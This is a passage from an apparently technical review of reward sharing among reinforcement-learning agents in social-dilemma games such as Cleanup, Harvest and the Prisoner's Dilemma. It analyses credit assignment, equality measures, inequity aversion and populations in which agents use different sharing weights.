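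The benefit of partial sharing looks fairly specific to Cleanup. Of the nine games Guo and colleagues tested, partial sharing did much better than full sharing only in Cleanup, and modestly better in a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma (260 against 227). In Gift Refinement, where tokens grow in value when agents give them away, full sharing returned 505 and the best partial ratio only 342. Cleanup probably differs because it needs agents to do different jobs, and too many can end up doing the same one. In Open Harvest, where full sharing also did best, every agent has to show the same restraint.

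Guo and colleagues didn't divide their agents into teams, so their results support only one of the five best credos. The evidence for high team weights comes from Radke and his co-authors, who used one map, and six agents wherever they compared several teams. The best number of cleaners surely depends on those choices. In the version of Cleanup that Willis and colleagues used, for example, waste builds up faster than a single agent can remove it, and their populations have seven agents. Two cleaners and four pickers is the best arrangement anyone observed in the six-agent experiments, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions, or the same best credo, on a map with a longer river or a smaller orchard.

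## Why full sharing can make learning worse

Under full sharing, whatever is best for the population is also best for each agent. So when a population with mixed weights earns more reward than a fully sharing one, as in Cleanup, bad incentives can't explain the difference. The fully sharing agents must have failed to learn behaviour that would have given all of them more reward.

Willis and colleagues found an example in Commons Harvest, a seven-agent version of Harvest. An agent training alone had learned to leave enough apples for more to grow. Seven agents that fully shared their rewards later collected less in total than that one agent had. All seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh used the lone agent's policy, but they never learned to do this.

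### How sharing can reward unpaid work

In their 2023 work on team size, Radke and colleagues explain why a little sharing should help agents learn and too much should hurt. Their simplest example has two states, called here the switch and the store. At each timestep, an agent stays where it is or moves to the other state. Visiting the switch earns nothing but makes a reward r available at the store. Once agents have collected it, an agent has to visit the switch again. The switch corresponds to the river in Cleanup and the store to the orchard.

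An agent without teammates always receives 0 at the switch. On a team of n agents that share equally, it receives at least r/n there whenever a teammate collects a reward at the same time. Theorem 1 says that the chance of this rises with the size of the team. If each teammate is away from the store with probability ζ, the chance that at least one is there is

1 − ζ^(n−1).

With ζ = 0.75, this is 25% for an agent with one teammate, 58% with three and 76% with five. Radke and colleagues conclude that the switch is more attractive to agents on teams and that they visit it more often.

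That conclusion doesn't follow directly from the theorem, which compares an agent on a team with an agent alone. An agent deciding where to go has to compare the switch with other places. It receives its share of a teammate's reward wherever it stands, so this immediate reward doesn't favour the switch. The difference appears a little later, because the store runs out if nobody visits the switch. Sharing makes that difference easier to learn, because an agent with a teammate at the store can stay at the switch and still learn that its visit was useful, whereas a lone agent has to go to the store to find out.

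### How averaging hides an agent's own effect

Averaging has the opposite effect. As a team grows, its members' high and low rewards increasingly cancel out, so the average reward varies less from one timestep to the next. Radke and colleagues call a game information-sparse if an agent's reward depends too little on its actions for the agent to learn. By Theorem 2, the information that the team's actions carry about its return falls to zero as the team grows without limit, so any game would become information-sparse with a large enough team.

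The idea is reasonable, but the proof has problems. It gives the variance of the average as σ²/√n, but the variance of an average of n independent rewards is σ²/n. It also measures information by the entropy, or unpredictability, of a normal distribution, which falls to minus infinity, not zero, as the variance shrinks. A small variance also doesn't prevent learning by itself, since multiplying all rewards by 100 would make the variance large again without adding any information.

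A sounder argument compares the agent's own contribution with everybody else's. In an average of n independent rewards with equal variance, each agent supplies 1/n of the variance. If the rewards also follow a normal distribution, the average carries

−½ log₂(1 − 1/n)

bits of information about any one agent's reward. That is 0.5 bits in a team of two, 0.13 in a team of six and 0.02 in a team of 30, and it does fall to zero.

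Even so, a large group doesn't always prevent learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 agents under full sharing learned to cooperate with everyone, although by this measure each agent's own reward accounted for only 4% of the variance in its training reward. Each action had an immediate result, and the agents could learn from many separate meetings. In Cleanup, an action's effects can spread over hundreds of timesteps while the other agents are also acting.

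### Tests with growing teams

Radke and colleagues tested these ideas in a game called 4-States, which has two useless states in addition to the switch and the store. Agents kept a table of the estimated return of each action and trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 timesteps in each of 50 trials. They chose a random action 30% of the time, and 10% of moves ended in the wrong state.

A lone agent does best by alternating between the switch and the store, which earns half a reward per timestep. In a larger team, one agent should stay at the switch while the others collect. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. The pair probably earned close to its maximum, since exploration and failed moves made about a third of its behaviour random. Adding more agents had diminishing returns. Larger teams visited the switch too often and the store too seldom, and their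 estimates for the different actions were almost equal.

The lone agent apparently learned nothing. An agent moving at random would be at the store a quarter of the time and find a reward on half of those occasions, which comes to 25% of the best possible reward. Yet under the published rules, the lone agent should have been able to learn to alternate between the switch and the store, because going from the switch to the store always earns a reward and staying at the store never does. Some detail of the set-up may have held it back, so the large jump from one agent to two is weaker evidence that teammates help than it appears.

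In the single-team Cleanup trials, reward per agent was highest in teams of two and four, which split evenly between cleaning and picking. A team of three had two cleaners and one picker and earned slightly less than a team of two. In teams of more than four, reward fell and the agents' choices became more random, which suggests they settled less firmly into roles.

The third test used Neural MMO, a large game world in which agents forage. Radke and colleagues placed the forests and lakes far apart and rewarded agents only when the lower of their two stocks, food and water, went up. A lone agent earned nothing. Teams of two, three and four did best, and their members specialised in food or water. Agents in teams of five and nine converged on the same areas and got in each other's way.

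Each of these tests used a single team, so the population grew along with the group that shared rewards. More agents on the same map compete for the same apples or water, so the average reward could fall even if every agent learned perfectly. The earlier Cleanup experiments avoid this problem because they always used six agents, and small teams still earned a third more than one large team. The two-team Prisoner's Dilemma also avoids it because agents met in pairs and couldn't crowd each other out, yet agents in teams of 30 ended up playing almost at random.

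### How much of the training signal is the agent's own

Radke and Tilbury suggest that changing its credo could let an agent recover a stronger signal when too many others share its reward. The effective weights show how much stronger. If all agents' environment rewards are independent and vary equally, an agent's own reward supplies this share of the variance in its training reward:

(effective weight on its own reward)² / (sum of all squared effective weights).

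For six agents in three teams of two, this gives the following shares.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Own reward's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), full sharing | 17% |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 49% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 50% |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 56% |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 69% |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 71% |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 84% |
| (1, 0, 0), self-interest | 100% |

The five credos that did best in Cleanup all have shares between 49% and 71%, although they distribute their weight very differently. The experiments by Guo and colleagues show a similar pattern. With seven agents, the share is 14% under full sharing and 40% at an exchange ratio of 0.5, which gave the highest return. At a ratio of 0.25, the share is 73% and returns were lower. A clear signal is evidently not enough, since self-interested agents have the clearest signal and do worst.

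A small self weight matters more in larger populations. With weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8), the agent's own share rises from 56% with six agents to 87% with 100, while under full sharing it falls from 17% to 1%.

The calculation can't explain how agents learn to clean. A full-time cleaner eats no apples, so its own environment reward is always zero and adds no variation to its training reward. It can learn the value of cleaning only from the apples others eat, and moving from full sharing to (0.2, 0, 0.8) lowers the weight on each of those apples from 0.167 to 0.133.

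The self weight can help agents learn to pick apples. Suppose an agent shares rewards fully with n − 1 teammates who are all picking apples, and their harvests vary independently. If the agent eats an apple, only one of the n rewards in the average changes, and the random variation in the others can easily hide it. If it cleans the river, all of its teammates' harvests rise together, and this common rise doesn't cancel out. Relative to the random variation, the effect of eating an apple shrinks by a factor of √(n − 1), while the effect of cleaning grows by the same factor. Going from a team of two to a team of six makes eating an apple 2.2 times harder to detect and cleaning 2.2 times easier.

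This would help to explain why populations under full sharing had too many cleaners, and why large teams in 4-States visited the switch too often. It also fits the success of (0.2, 0, 0.8). Compared with full sharing among six agents, that credo makes the effect of eating an apple 2.5 times as large relative to the variation in the others' rewards. The effect of cleaning is as easy to detect as under full sharing, because the lower weight on the others' rewards shrinks the reward from their extra apples and the random variation by the same factor.

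Results from Guo and colleagues support this. At a ratio of 0.5, their agents cleaned 107 river tiles, about as many as the 110 under full sharing, but earned far more reward. The improvement must therefore have come from better picking or better-timed cleaning. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real pickers compete for the same apples and cleaning takes time to have an effect.

### Alignment and learnability

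NASA researchers described this problem years before the work on credo, in a theory of how to choose rewards for large groups of learning agents. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* says a reward should be factored, or aligned, meaning that an agent that increases its own reward always benefits the whole system. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mainly on the agent's own actions. Full sharing is perfectly aligned but hard to learn from in a large group. Agents usually learn more easily from a purely selfish reward, but in a social dilemma that reward is badly aligned. A mixed credo gives up some alignment to make the reward easier to learn from.

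Difference rewards offer a way to have both. An agent receives the total reward minus the total that the group would have earned if the agent had taken some fixed default action:

difference reward = total reward − total reward with the agent's action replaced.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's action, so any action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the total reward by the same amount. The two rewards are therefore perfectly aligned. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the subtraction also removes some of the noise that other agents' activity creates.

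In Cleanup, a difference reward with standing idle as the default would give an agent 1 for an apple that nobody else would have eaten and nothing for one that a neighbour was about to take. A cleaner would be credited with all the apples that would have been lost without it. Several agents can get credit for the same apple, so difference rewards don't preserve the total reward, whereas a credo that all agents share does. If a cleaner and a picker produce ten apples together and neither could have produced any alone, each is credited with ten.

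Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared difference rewards with full sharing in a packing problem in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the group tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used 3.3 bins on average, and 72% of their runs ended within one bin of the best value. Agents that all received the group's reward used 7.8 bins, and none of their runs came that close. Simulated annealing, a standard search method without learning agents, also did better than full sharing, using 6.0 bins, though Wolpert and colleagues had tuned it more.

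This comparison is good evidence that full sharing can fail purely because it is hard to learn from, since the agents had the same task and learning algorithm. However, difference rewards are easy to compute in a packing problem, where a formula gives the total for any arrangement. To compute them in Cleanup, a designer would have to rerun the game without each agent's action or train a model to predict what would have happened. A credo needs only the rewards that agents actually received.

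### Private preferences and team spirit

Another study that seems to favour some selfishness tested something rather different. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent on

α × shared task reward + (1 − α) × reward for acting as it prefers.

The best joint action for the task can remain an equilibrium even when agents prefer something else. If task reward has weight α and preference reward has weight 1 − α, an agent that would gain 1 in preference reward but lose 3 in task reward by switching actions will not switch when α is above 1/4.

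In the first task, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10 by 10 grid. The task reward was +1 for a catch, −1 for failing to catch it within 100 steps and 0 otherwise. In the second, four agents each played a note, and the group earned reward for valid chords and varied sequences. In both tasks, a mixture usually beat the pure task reward. For the predators, a search over mixtures found values of α between 0.09 and 0.35. With these values, they caught the prey in an average of 17.7 steps and did more than twice as well as the strongest baseline. In the chord task, the best mixture did more than three times better than the pure task reward.

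These gains don't show that an agent should keep part of the task reward for itself. The preference reward came from examples of existing behaviour, and three of the four kinds of predator preferred strategies that could already catch the prey. These predators received useful guidance at every step, while the task rewarded them only at the end. But Durugkar and colleagues also found that predators that preferred random actions did better with a mixture than with the task reward alone, so guidance can't fully explain the gains. Random preferences may have encouraged exploration.

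OpenAI Five provides a closer parallel to credo. Its team spirit τ corresponds to the credo (1 − τ, τ, 0) in a team of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that starting with a low τ reduces the variance of the updates early in training, when agents are still acquiring individual skills. When OpenAI trained the agents a second time, it started τ at 0.3 and began raising it to 0.8 after 13 days. By the formula for independent rewards, an agent's own reward supplied 98% of the variance at τ = 0.3 and 56% at τ = 0.8. OpenAI had planned to finish at 1.0, as in the original training, which would have reduced the share to 20%, but the new agents reached the original agents' skill before then.

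This schedule uses selfishness as a temporary aid to learning rather than as the final setting, which suggests that full sharing does less harm once agents have basic skills. But OpenAI said that the schedule was far from optimised. It also changed other training settings during the same run, so the run doesn't measure how much team spirit contributed.

### Would better credit assignment remove the advantage?

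If full sharing fails because agents can't tell which actions helped, a better learning algorithm might solve the problem and remove the reason for partial selfishness. According to *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), most methods for training cooperative agents keep the shared reward and rely on the learning algorithm to assign credit. MAPPO, a multiagent form of PPO, uses a centralised critic, a network that estimates returns using information from all agents during training. COMA estimates how much an agent's action contributed by comparing it with the other actions the agent could have taken. Value decomposition splits the estimated value of the group's joint action into a part for each agent.

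Guo and colleagues tested two such methods, MAPPO and value decomposition, in Cleanup. MAPPO performed strongly, and its agents cleaned 134 tiles, more than under any other method in the comparison. Agents using value decomposition cleaned only 14. Guo and colleagues attribute that method's weakness in harder dilemmas to its assumption that the agents' values add up, which can't represent complex interactions. In Gift Refinement and one version of Harvest, MAPPO learned less steadily and did worse than independent learners under full sharing, because its critic had to process every agent's observations at once.

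MAPPO's success in Cleanup supports the objection but isn't conclusive. Guo and colleagues didn't combine MAPPO with partial sharing, so some selfishness might have improved its results too. They also used different training settings for MAPPO and the independent learners.

Willis and colleagues introduced reward sharing only after their agents had learned to clean and pick alone and then trained in gradually larger groups. The agents then shared more and more of their reward. In Cleanup, the total reward was highest, at 4,613, when each of the seven agents kept 25% of its own reward. This is the same 2:1 ratio that worked best for Guo and colleagues. When agents kept only 18%, close to the 14% of full sharing, the total was 4,313, but the difference was not statistically significant.

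The 25% setting was thus only 7% ahead of the 18% setting, compared with 36% in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The two versions of Cleanup differ, so preparation may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a smaller lead would be expected if partial selfishness mainly helps agents learn skills that these agents already had. When Willis and colleagues skipped the gradual introduction of other agents and of sharing, partial selfishness again did best, although full sharing also led to cooperation. They suggest that when an agent keeps more of its own reward, credit assignment is easier and the agent has less opportunity to be lazy.

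In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) try to improve credit assignment without making agents selfish. They keep the group's total reward as the goal but remove noise by leaving out rewards that an action could not have affected. Their method tracks which agents can influence each other and how long that influence takes to spread. If an agent's action can't affect another agent for ten timesteps, the other agent's rewards during those timesteps don't count towards the action.

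Le and Ta proved that the method needs fewer samples when agents interact little. It has no advantage when every agent constantly affects all the others, because almost no rewards can be left out. They tested it on fully cooperative tasks, where it matched or beat strong methods based on purely individual or purely shared rewards. Cleanup may be harder, since all agents depend on the same river, but the delay between cleaning and the growth of new apples could still make some rewards safe to ignore.

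Radke and colleagues point out that value decomposition needs a fully cooperative population, access to the agents' learning algorithms and a separate training phase. None of these is available when different owners train the agents, so a credo could still be useful there even if a central trainer would do better with full sharing. To test whether the advantage comes from credit assignment, researchers could train MAPPO or difference-reward agents in the same version of Cleanup, with and without a self weight of 0.2. If the self weight no longer helped, the objection would be right.

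## Equality and how it is measured

A population can earn more in total while some of its members earn nothing, as full-time cleaners do in Cleanup. Radke and colleagues therefore also measured how evenly each population's reward was spread, with an index they took from McKee and colleagues:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N² × mean reward)

The subtracted term is the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents receive the same reward and 1/6 if one of six agents receives everything. The index does not depend on the total reward, so doubling every agent's reward leaves it unchanged.

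The credos that earned the most in Cleanup also had high equality, higher than that of self-interested populations. Radke and colleagues attribute the result for high team weights to the two cleaners always being on different teams, so each had a teammate who picked apples and shared the reward. Equality was exactly 1 under full sharing.

### Equality before and after blending

Full sharing gets a perfect equality score regardless of how the agents behave, because Radke and colleagues calculate equality from credo-based rewards. Under full sharing, these rewards are identical even if one agent eats every apple.

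To see how much the blending matters, suppose four pickers earn 1 each and two cleaners earn 0, with the cleaners on different teams of two. In the table, only the credo changes, while this behaviour stays fixed. The figures are this report's calculations, not Radke and colleagues'.

| Credo used for blending | Each cleaner | A cleaner's teammate | Each picker on the third team | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
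| None (environment reward) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| (0.2, 0, 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| (0, 0, 1), full sharing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

Blending rewards can raise measured equality from 0.67 to 1 without any change in the agents' behaviour. When the team weight is zero, blending multiplies the Gini index by the self weight ψ, so self, team and population weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8) cut measured inequality by four fifths.

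Equality should be computed from the blended rewards if agents actually transfer reward to one another, and from the environment rewards if they only value each other's reward.

This choice can reverse the ranking of credos. When some agents only clean and the rest eat equal amounts, equality of environment reward is the fraction of agents who pick. In the typical trial under full sharing, two of the six agents picked, so equality was about 0.33. For the mixed credos with four pickers, it was 0.67. Full sharing is therefore no longer the most equal arrangement when measured on environment reward, and is less equal than the mixtures that out-earned it.

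The comparison with self-interested agents is also uncertain. These agents share no reward, so their equality index already uses environment reward. If one agent cleaned and the other five ate equal amounts, the index would be 0.83, higher than the 0.67 for mixed populations before their rewards are blended. Mixed credos may therefore be more equal than self-interest only when equality is measured on blended reward.

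Other studies confirm that full sharing can produce very unequal environment rewards. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents on their average reward in Cleanup. Equality, measured on individual rewards, was only 0.44, as one agent monopolised the apples and another mainly cleaned. McKee and colleagues also found low equality in populations of altruists, whose target was for others to receive all the reward. It was 0.41 in Cleanup and 0.29 in a version of Harvest, where self-interested agents scored 0.90. Most of the altruists worked for the group, while a few collected nearly everything.

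### Who ends up better off

The index doesn't measure the size of the rewards, so it can't show whether the worst-off agents gain from a change of credo. The average rewards in the credo experiments allow a rough estimate, if we assume that agents actually transfer the shared reward and that cleaners eat no apples. Under full sharing, every agent receives 230. Under (0.2, 0, 0.8), the average is 305.5 and a cleaner receives 0.8 × 305.5 = 244, so all six agents are better off than under full sharing, despite the lower equality.

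Under (0.2, 0.8, 0) the average is nearly as high, at 299.4, but a cleaner receives only 40% of its teammate's harvest. If the four pickers eat equal amounts, each cleaner gets 180, well below what full sharing provides. With the larger apple counts from the typical trial, it would get 240. Two credos with almost the same total reward could therefore give cleaners very different rewards.

Several other measures combine the amount of reward with its distribution. McKee and colleagues used the median return, which falls to zero if most agents earn nothing but may not reflect a minority of cleaners who receive no reward. Kim and Sycara used the average, geometric mean and lowest return. All three belong to the α-fairness family, in which a higher α gives more weight to the agents with the least reward. The lowest return shows most directly whether any agent is left with nothing.

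### Unequal labour and a team that free-rides

The same index can measure how equally agents share the cleaning. It is 0.33 when two of six agents do all the cleaning in equal amounts, and 0.67 when four do. If each agent only cleans or only harvests, and the members of each group do equally well, equality of labour and equality of environment reward add up to 1. Having more cleaners divides the work among more agents but leaves fewer to collect apples, so agents can be equal in both labour and reward only if they take turns at cleaning and harvesting.

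How much unequal labour matters depends on whether the agents are simulated or human. A simulated agent that cleans loses only the apples it could have eaten instead, so an equal share of the harvest largely makes up for the work. A person might well object to the cleaning itself, even with an equal share.

Dividing agents into teams creates a further inequality. When three teams of two share rewards fully within each team, each member of the team without a cleaner receives twice as much as anyone else. Radke and colleagues reported in 2022 that this structure was less equal than two teams of three and warned that even slight inequality might harm a system in the long run.

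The sharing rule alone could explain the difference between the two structures. If two agents clean and receive nothing while the other four pick one apple each, equality before sharing is 0.67 in both structures. Two teams of three can each have one cleaner and two pickers, so every agent receives 0.67 apples after sharing and equality is 1. With three teams of two, equality after sharing is 0.83.

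A small population weight would give the working teams only a little of the third team's harvest. Under weights of (0, 0.8, 0.2), equality for the same behaviour rises from 0.83 to 0.87, but the third team's members still receive 75% more than the others.

### Agents that dislike inequality

A credo reduces inequality only as a side effect. Hughes and colleagues instead gave agents a direct reason to care about the gap. They adapted a 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which agent i's utility is

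Rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

Both averages are taken over all N − 1 other agents. An agent who isn't ahead counts as zero in the average for agents ahead, and one who isn't behind counts as zero in the average for agents behind. Hughes and colleagues describe α as a simple model of envy and β as a simple model of guilt.

When an agent's reward is higher than everyone else's, guilt resembles a credo with no team weight, because the agent's utility is (1 − β) times its own reward plus β times the others' average. When its reward is lower than everyone else's, envy makes its utility (1 + α) times its own reward minus α times the others' average. The agent then gains when the others lose, which no credo allows.

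Hughes and colleagues compared agents' smoothed rewards, not their rewards at a single timestep. An agent's smoothed reward is its latest reward plus its previous smoothed reward, slightly reduced. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. The guilt weight, β, is small, but an apple stays in the smoothed reward for many timesteps and adds to the penalty in each. If the smoothed reward shrank by 5% per timestep, for example, the penalties for one apple would eventually add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, the apple's full value.

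Groups of five agents trained in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt led two agents to consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more than groups of self-interested agents. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably, because it punished agents that took too many apples.

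Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly by improving credit assignment. A free-rider normally suffers the consequences much later, when the apples run out, whereas guilt penalises it as soon as it gets ahead. When they tested this by delaying the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the signal's timing matters, not just the change in incentives.

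Guilt and envy both have drawbacks. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so guilt works only if nearly the whole population has it. Envious agents can reduce inequality by destroying reward, and in Harvest, fines used up much of what the group gained. In a simpler test, an envious agent pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, although it gained none itself.

### Agents with different rewards or abilities

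Comparing rewards is a sensible test of cooperation only if agents that behave alike earn similar rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets five years and the cooperator three, so by raw outcomes the exploited prisoner looks better off than the exploiter.

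Their solution is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward by its own range:

(current value − lowest value so far) / (highest value so far − lowest value so far)

In the example, rescaling by each prisoner's possible outcomes gives the defector 1 and the cooperator 0 when only one defects, and gives both 0.67 when they cooperate. Demir and colleagues also let agents with more influence have a stronger social motive. In their version, agents learn how others are doing only from the agents they can see, which also pass on information about the rest.

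The experiments tested the method with DQN agents in two games. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and each is penalised when the other takes a coin of its colour. Harvest had ten agents. One set of experiments gave half of the agents a reward of 0.5 for each item and the other half 1.5. Another set varied the agents' abilities. In Harvest, for example, half of the agents had a wider beam for temporarily removing others from the game.

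Inequity aversion failed in Harvest when rewards were unequal, because the low-reward agents earned less than the others however well they behaved, and the envy penalty was so large that they stopped moving. Agents with a target angle of 45°, which also favours equal rewards, apparently singled out high-reward agents for removal to narrow the gap. The modified versions of both methods eliminated these patterns and led to more cooperation, and in Coins they also learned to cooperate faster. But the main comparisons apply all three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributed.

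Rescaling changes the meaning of equality. If all ten Harvest agents ate the same number of apples, half of them would receive a third as much reward as the others. Equality of raw reward would be 0.75, but Demir and colleagues would regard the outcome as fair. That is reasonable for judging whether agents cooperate, though it ignores the difference in reward. The method also takes each agent's range from its own experience, so an agent that others have exploited throughout an episode will have a low maximum and may appear to be doing well.

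### When individual and collective goals conflict

Kim and Sycara tried to make environment rewards more equal by changing how agents learn. Their method, FCGrad, has each agent try to increase both its own return and the population's average return. For each return, the agent calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to its policy would increase that return fastest. The two gradients conflict if following one would reduce the other return.

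If the gradients of the agent's own return and the population's average return don't conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of the two. If they do, it follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. A cleaner with a below-average return therefore looks for ways to earn more without reducing the population's average, while a picker with an above-average return looks for ways to raise that average without reducing its own return.

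The experiments used three games with built-in advantages for some agents. In Coins, 15 out of 16 coins belonged to one of the two agents. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents started each episode closer to the apples. The table converts the published Gini indices, all based on individual rewards, into equality values.

| Training method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
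| Full sharing | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| FCGrad | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The fixed mixture is FCGrad without its rule for conflicts. It adds the two gradients in constant proportions, which is essentially the same as training on a credo with no team weight. The equivalent credos are (0.5, 0, 0.5) in Coins, (0.3, 0, 0.7) in Cleanup and (0.2, 0, 0.8) in Harvest. In Cleanup, equality was 0.73 with the fixed mixture and 0.44 under full sharing. Since the measure excludes shared reward, the agents must have divided the apples more evenly. This is better evidence than the credo study's blended index that mixed weights can promote equality, although it comes from only four runs per method.

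The rule for conflicts increased equality a little further in all three games. In Cleanup, FCGrad roughly matched full sharing on average return and had the highest return for the worst-off agent. In Harvest, it scored highest on both measures.

Kim and Sycara also proved that, under certain assumptions, no update reduces either return and the gap between the two eventually disappears. The proof considers changes to only one agent's policy. When all agents learn at once, one agent's update can still lower another's return, so the guarantee doesn't clearly extend to the whole population. The gap also disappears only if conflicts keep recurring, which Kim and Sycara acknowledge may not happen. The equality of 0.78 in Cleanup is well short of the complete equality the theorem predicts.

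### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues measured equality of reward and labour when they tested their formula, which combines altruism with a preference for equal outcomes. Two agents played a harder version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The agents with the combined preference gave 30% of the weight to their own reward and 70% to the other agent's, and had a fairness parameter ρ of 0.2. The researchers ran ten trials of 50,000 episodes for each method.

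| Training method | Total reward per timestep | Equality of reward | Equality of labour | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Full sharing | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Wei and colleagues' index divides by N − 1 where the credo formula divides by N, so their index ranges from 0 to 1 even for two agents. Two agents can't score below 0.5 on the credo scale, where equality of reward is 0.53 under full sharing and about 0.89 for the combined preference.

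Under full sharing, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The agents did almost the same total amount of cleaning as with the combined preference, but it produced far fewer apples. Specialisation was inefficient here, whereas in Radke and colleagues' six-agent populations the right number of specialists earned the most. The unreliable beam may partly explain this, because a lone cleaner has more trouble keeping up. When the beam always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten trials.

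Wei and colleagues varied one parameter at a time to separate the effects of altruism from those of a preference for equality. Lowering ρ from 1 (a purely linear blend) to −0.2 spread both reward and labour more equally among the agents without significantly changing the amount of cleaning. Giving more weight to the other agent's reward increased cleaning, but both kinds of equality collapsed when the agents gave almost no weight to their own. This suggests that altruism leads agents to clean the river, while the preference for equality leads them to share the work.

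The Harvest results show that equality is a poor goal by itself. Self-interested agents had the most equal rewards, at 0.99, because they depleted the orchard together. They earned 0.49 per timestep. The combined preference lowered equality to 0.96 but raised the total to 0.72, although this comparison used only one random seed.

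## Populations whose members have different weights

A self-interested agent can exploit one that weights others' reward. The main credo experiments couldn't show this, because Radke and colleagues gave all agents in a population the same credo and left differing credos to future work. Other researchers have mixed selfish and generous agents, or changed an agent's weights from one episode to the next.

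### A selfish agent and a sharing agent

Take the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. One player is self-interested, with the credo (1, 0, 0), and the other shares fully, with (0, 0, 1). The self-interested agent defects as before. The sharing agent trains on the average of the two rewards, so it faces this choice:

| Sharing agent's action | Self-interested agent's environment reward | Sharing agent's environment reward | Sharing agent's credo-based reward |
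|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sharing agent cooperates and loses 1 every round, but its training reward is 2, so further training reinforces its cooperation. Together the two agents earn 4, half of what two sharing agents would earn.

A more moderate credo doesn't solve the problem. With two players and no team weight, cooperating earns an agent a higher weighted reward than defecting once the population weight exceeds 1/3, and by the same margin whether the other player cooperates or defects. In this game, any credo that ends the dilemma between two agents who share it therefore also leaves each of them open to exploitation.

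The outcome is quite different if sharing is a transfer, where the sharing agent hands over half of whatever it earns and tries to maximise what it has left. Cooperating would reduce what it keeps by 0.5 and bring it nothing, so it defects. Its self-interested partner cooperates, because giving up 1 provides the sharing agent with 5, of which 2.5 comes back to the partner. The sharing agent ends up with 2.5 and its partner with 1.5, whereas two self-interested agents would have had nothing. This result requires that the partner can rely on the transfer.

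### Five teams with different credos

In his thesis, Radke mixed credos among the 25 agents of the larger Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the five teams was self-interested, fully team-weighted or fully sharing. For example, one population had one self-interested team, three team-weighted teams and one sharing team. Five teams can be divided among three credos in 21 ways, 18 of them mixed. Radke used the same nine combinations of cost c and chance ν of meeting a teammate as in his experiments where all teams had the same credo. He recorded how often agents cooperated with teammates and outsiders, and which credo's teams earned the highest and lowest average reward.

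The table below uses the payoffs to estimate the average environment reward per meeting for the example population when c = 1. These are calculated values, not Radke's data. They depend on whether the team-weighted agents help outsiders. Those agents have an incentive to help only their teammates, but in uniform populations they often helped outsiders too.

| Team-weighted agents help | ν | Self-interested team | Team-weighted teams | Sharing team |
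|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only teammates | 0.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Only teammates | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Only teammates | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 0.06 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Team-weighted agents that follow their incentives earn the most in all three cases, because they help each other and take from the sharing team. If team-weighted agents instead help everyone, the self-interested team earns the most at the two lower values of ν. At ν = 0.5 it earns the least, because half of its members' meetings are with fellow defectors.

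A self-interested team earns more than a sharing team whenever ν is below 0.2 + 0.8c/b, as long as the other teams treat the two alike. With b = 5, this threshold is 0.36, 0.52 and 0.68 for costs of 1, 2 and 3. Sharing should therefore beat self-interest in only one of the nine environments, the one with the lowest cost and the most meetings between teammates. Generous agents do well if they mostly meet each other, which depends on the matching rule.

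### Mixed preferences in Cleanup and Harvest

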